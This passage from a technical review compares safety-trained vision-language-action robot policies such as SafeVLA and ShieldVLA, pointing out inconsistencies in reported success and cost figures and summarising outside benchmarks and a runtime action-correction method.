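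The same definition doesn't fit the row without safety training. Its success rates of 45% and 15% almost match the pretrained SPOC policy's ordinary success rates in the original experiments, 43% and 14%, and its costs match too. If these were safe success rates, nearly every success would have been free of violations, which is hard to believe for a policy averaging 13 violations per episode. The rows may therefore use different definitions, in which case the table understates how much both safety methods improved safe success.

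The average cost reduction compared with SafeVLA's method also differs between the abstract, which reports 57%, and the table, which gives about 47%. The 57% figure is correct only if ShieldVLA's cost on the simulated car was zero, as the text states, but the table lists it as 1.3. On the OpenVLA-OFT task, episodes end as soon as the arm touches the cylinder, yet the policy without safety training has an average cost of 45. The cost must count something other than contacts, perhaps steps spent too close to the cylinder.

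These errors make the exact size of ShieldVLA's advantage unreliable, but they don't reverse the ranking, since ShieldVLA has higher success and lower cost than SafeVLA's method in every row.

Tayal and Nambi also changed the colours and lighting in the OmniVLA task. When both changed, cost rose by about 55% for both ShieldVLA and SafeVLA's method. When only the colours changed, it rose by 13% for ShieldVLA and 55% for SafeVLA's method. ShieldVLA had the lower cost throughout.

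### Tests by other groups

Several newer benchmarks measure how safe large VLAs are after imitation learning. In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT completed 48% of episodes, but one in eight of those successes was unsafe, and another 15% of all episodes were unsafe failures. *SafeVLA-Bench* found almost the same share of safe episodes for OpenVLA (77.4%) and π0 (77.5%) on LIBERO, although π0 succeeded in 94% of episodes and OpenVLA in 69%. More capable policies therefore aren't automatically safer, but these results don't show whether a Lagrangian constraint is a good way to make them safer.

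Recent work on π0.5 mostly compares methods that correct actions directly. *ActSafeGuard* kept every action within fixed position limits and raised average success from 75% to 80%. Its main comparison is with other ways of correcting actions, such as cutting off movements at the limit, and includes no policy trained with a multiplier. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) uses SafeLIBERO, but compares its method with the original π0.5 and AEGIS. It also takes obstacle positions from the simulator, so it doesn't test recognizing obstacles from camera images.

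The closest outside test of SafeVLA uses the original small policy. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested both the pretrained and safety-trained policies on the three Safety-CHORES tasks. They left the networks unchanged and added a program that re-evaluates the next action when the robot appears to be in trouble. The program favours actions to which the policy assigns high probability and that leave a way to finish the task safely.

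The program lowered the average cost in all six combinations of policy and task, by between 1.9% and 57.5%, and changed success rates by no more than 2.5 percentage points. In one object-search episode, the policy alone kept retrying a blocked movement and failed with a cost of 23. With the program, the robot found another route and reached the apple, though it still had a cost of 11. The safety-trained policy also improved, so some of its remaining violations were avoidable without further training.
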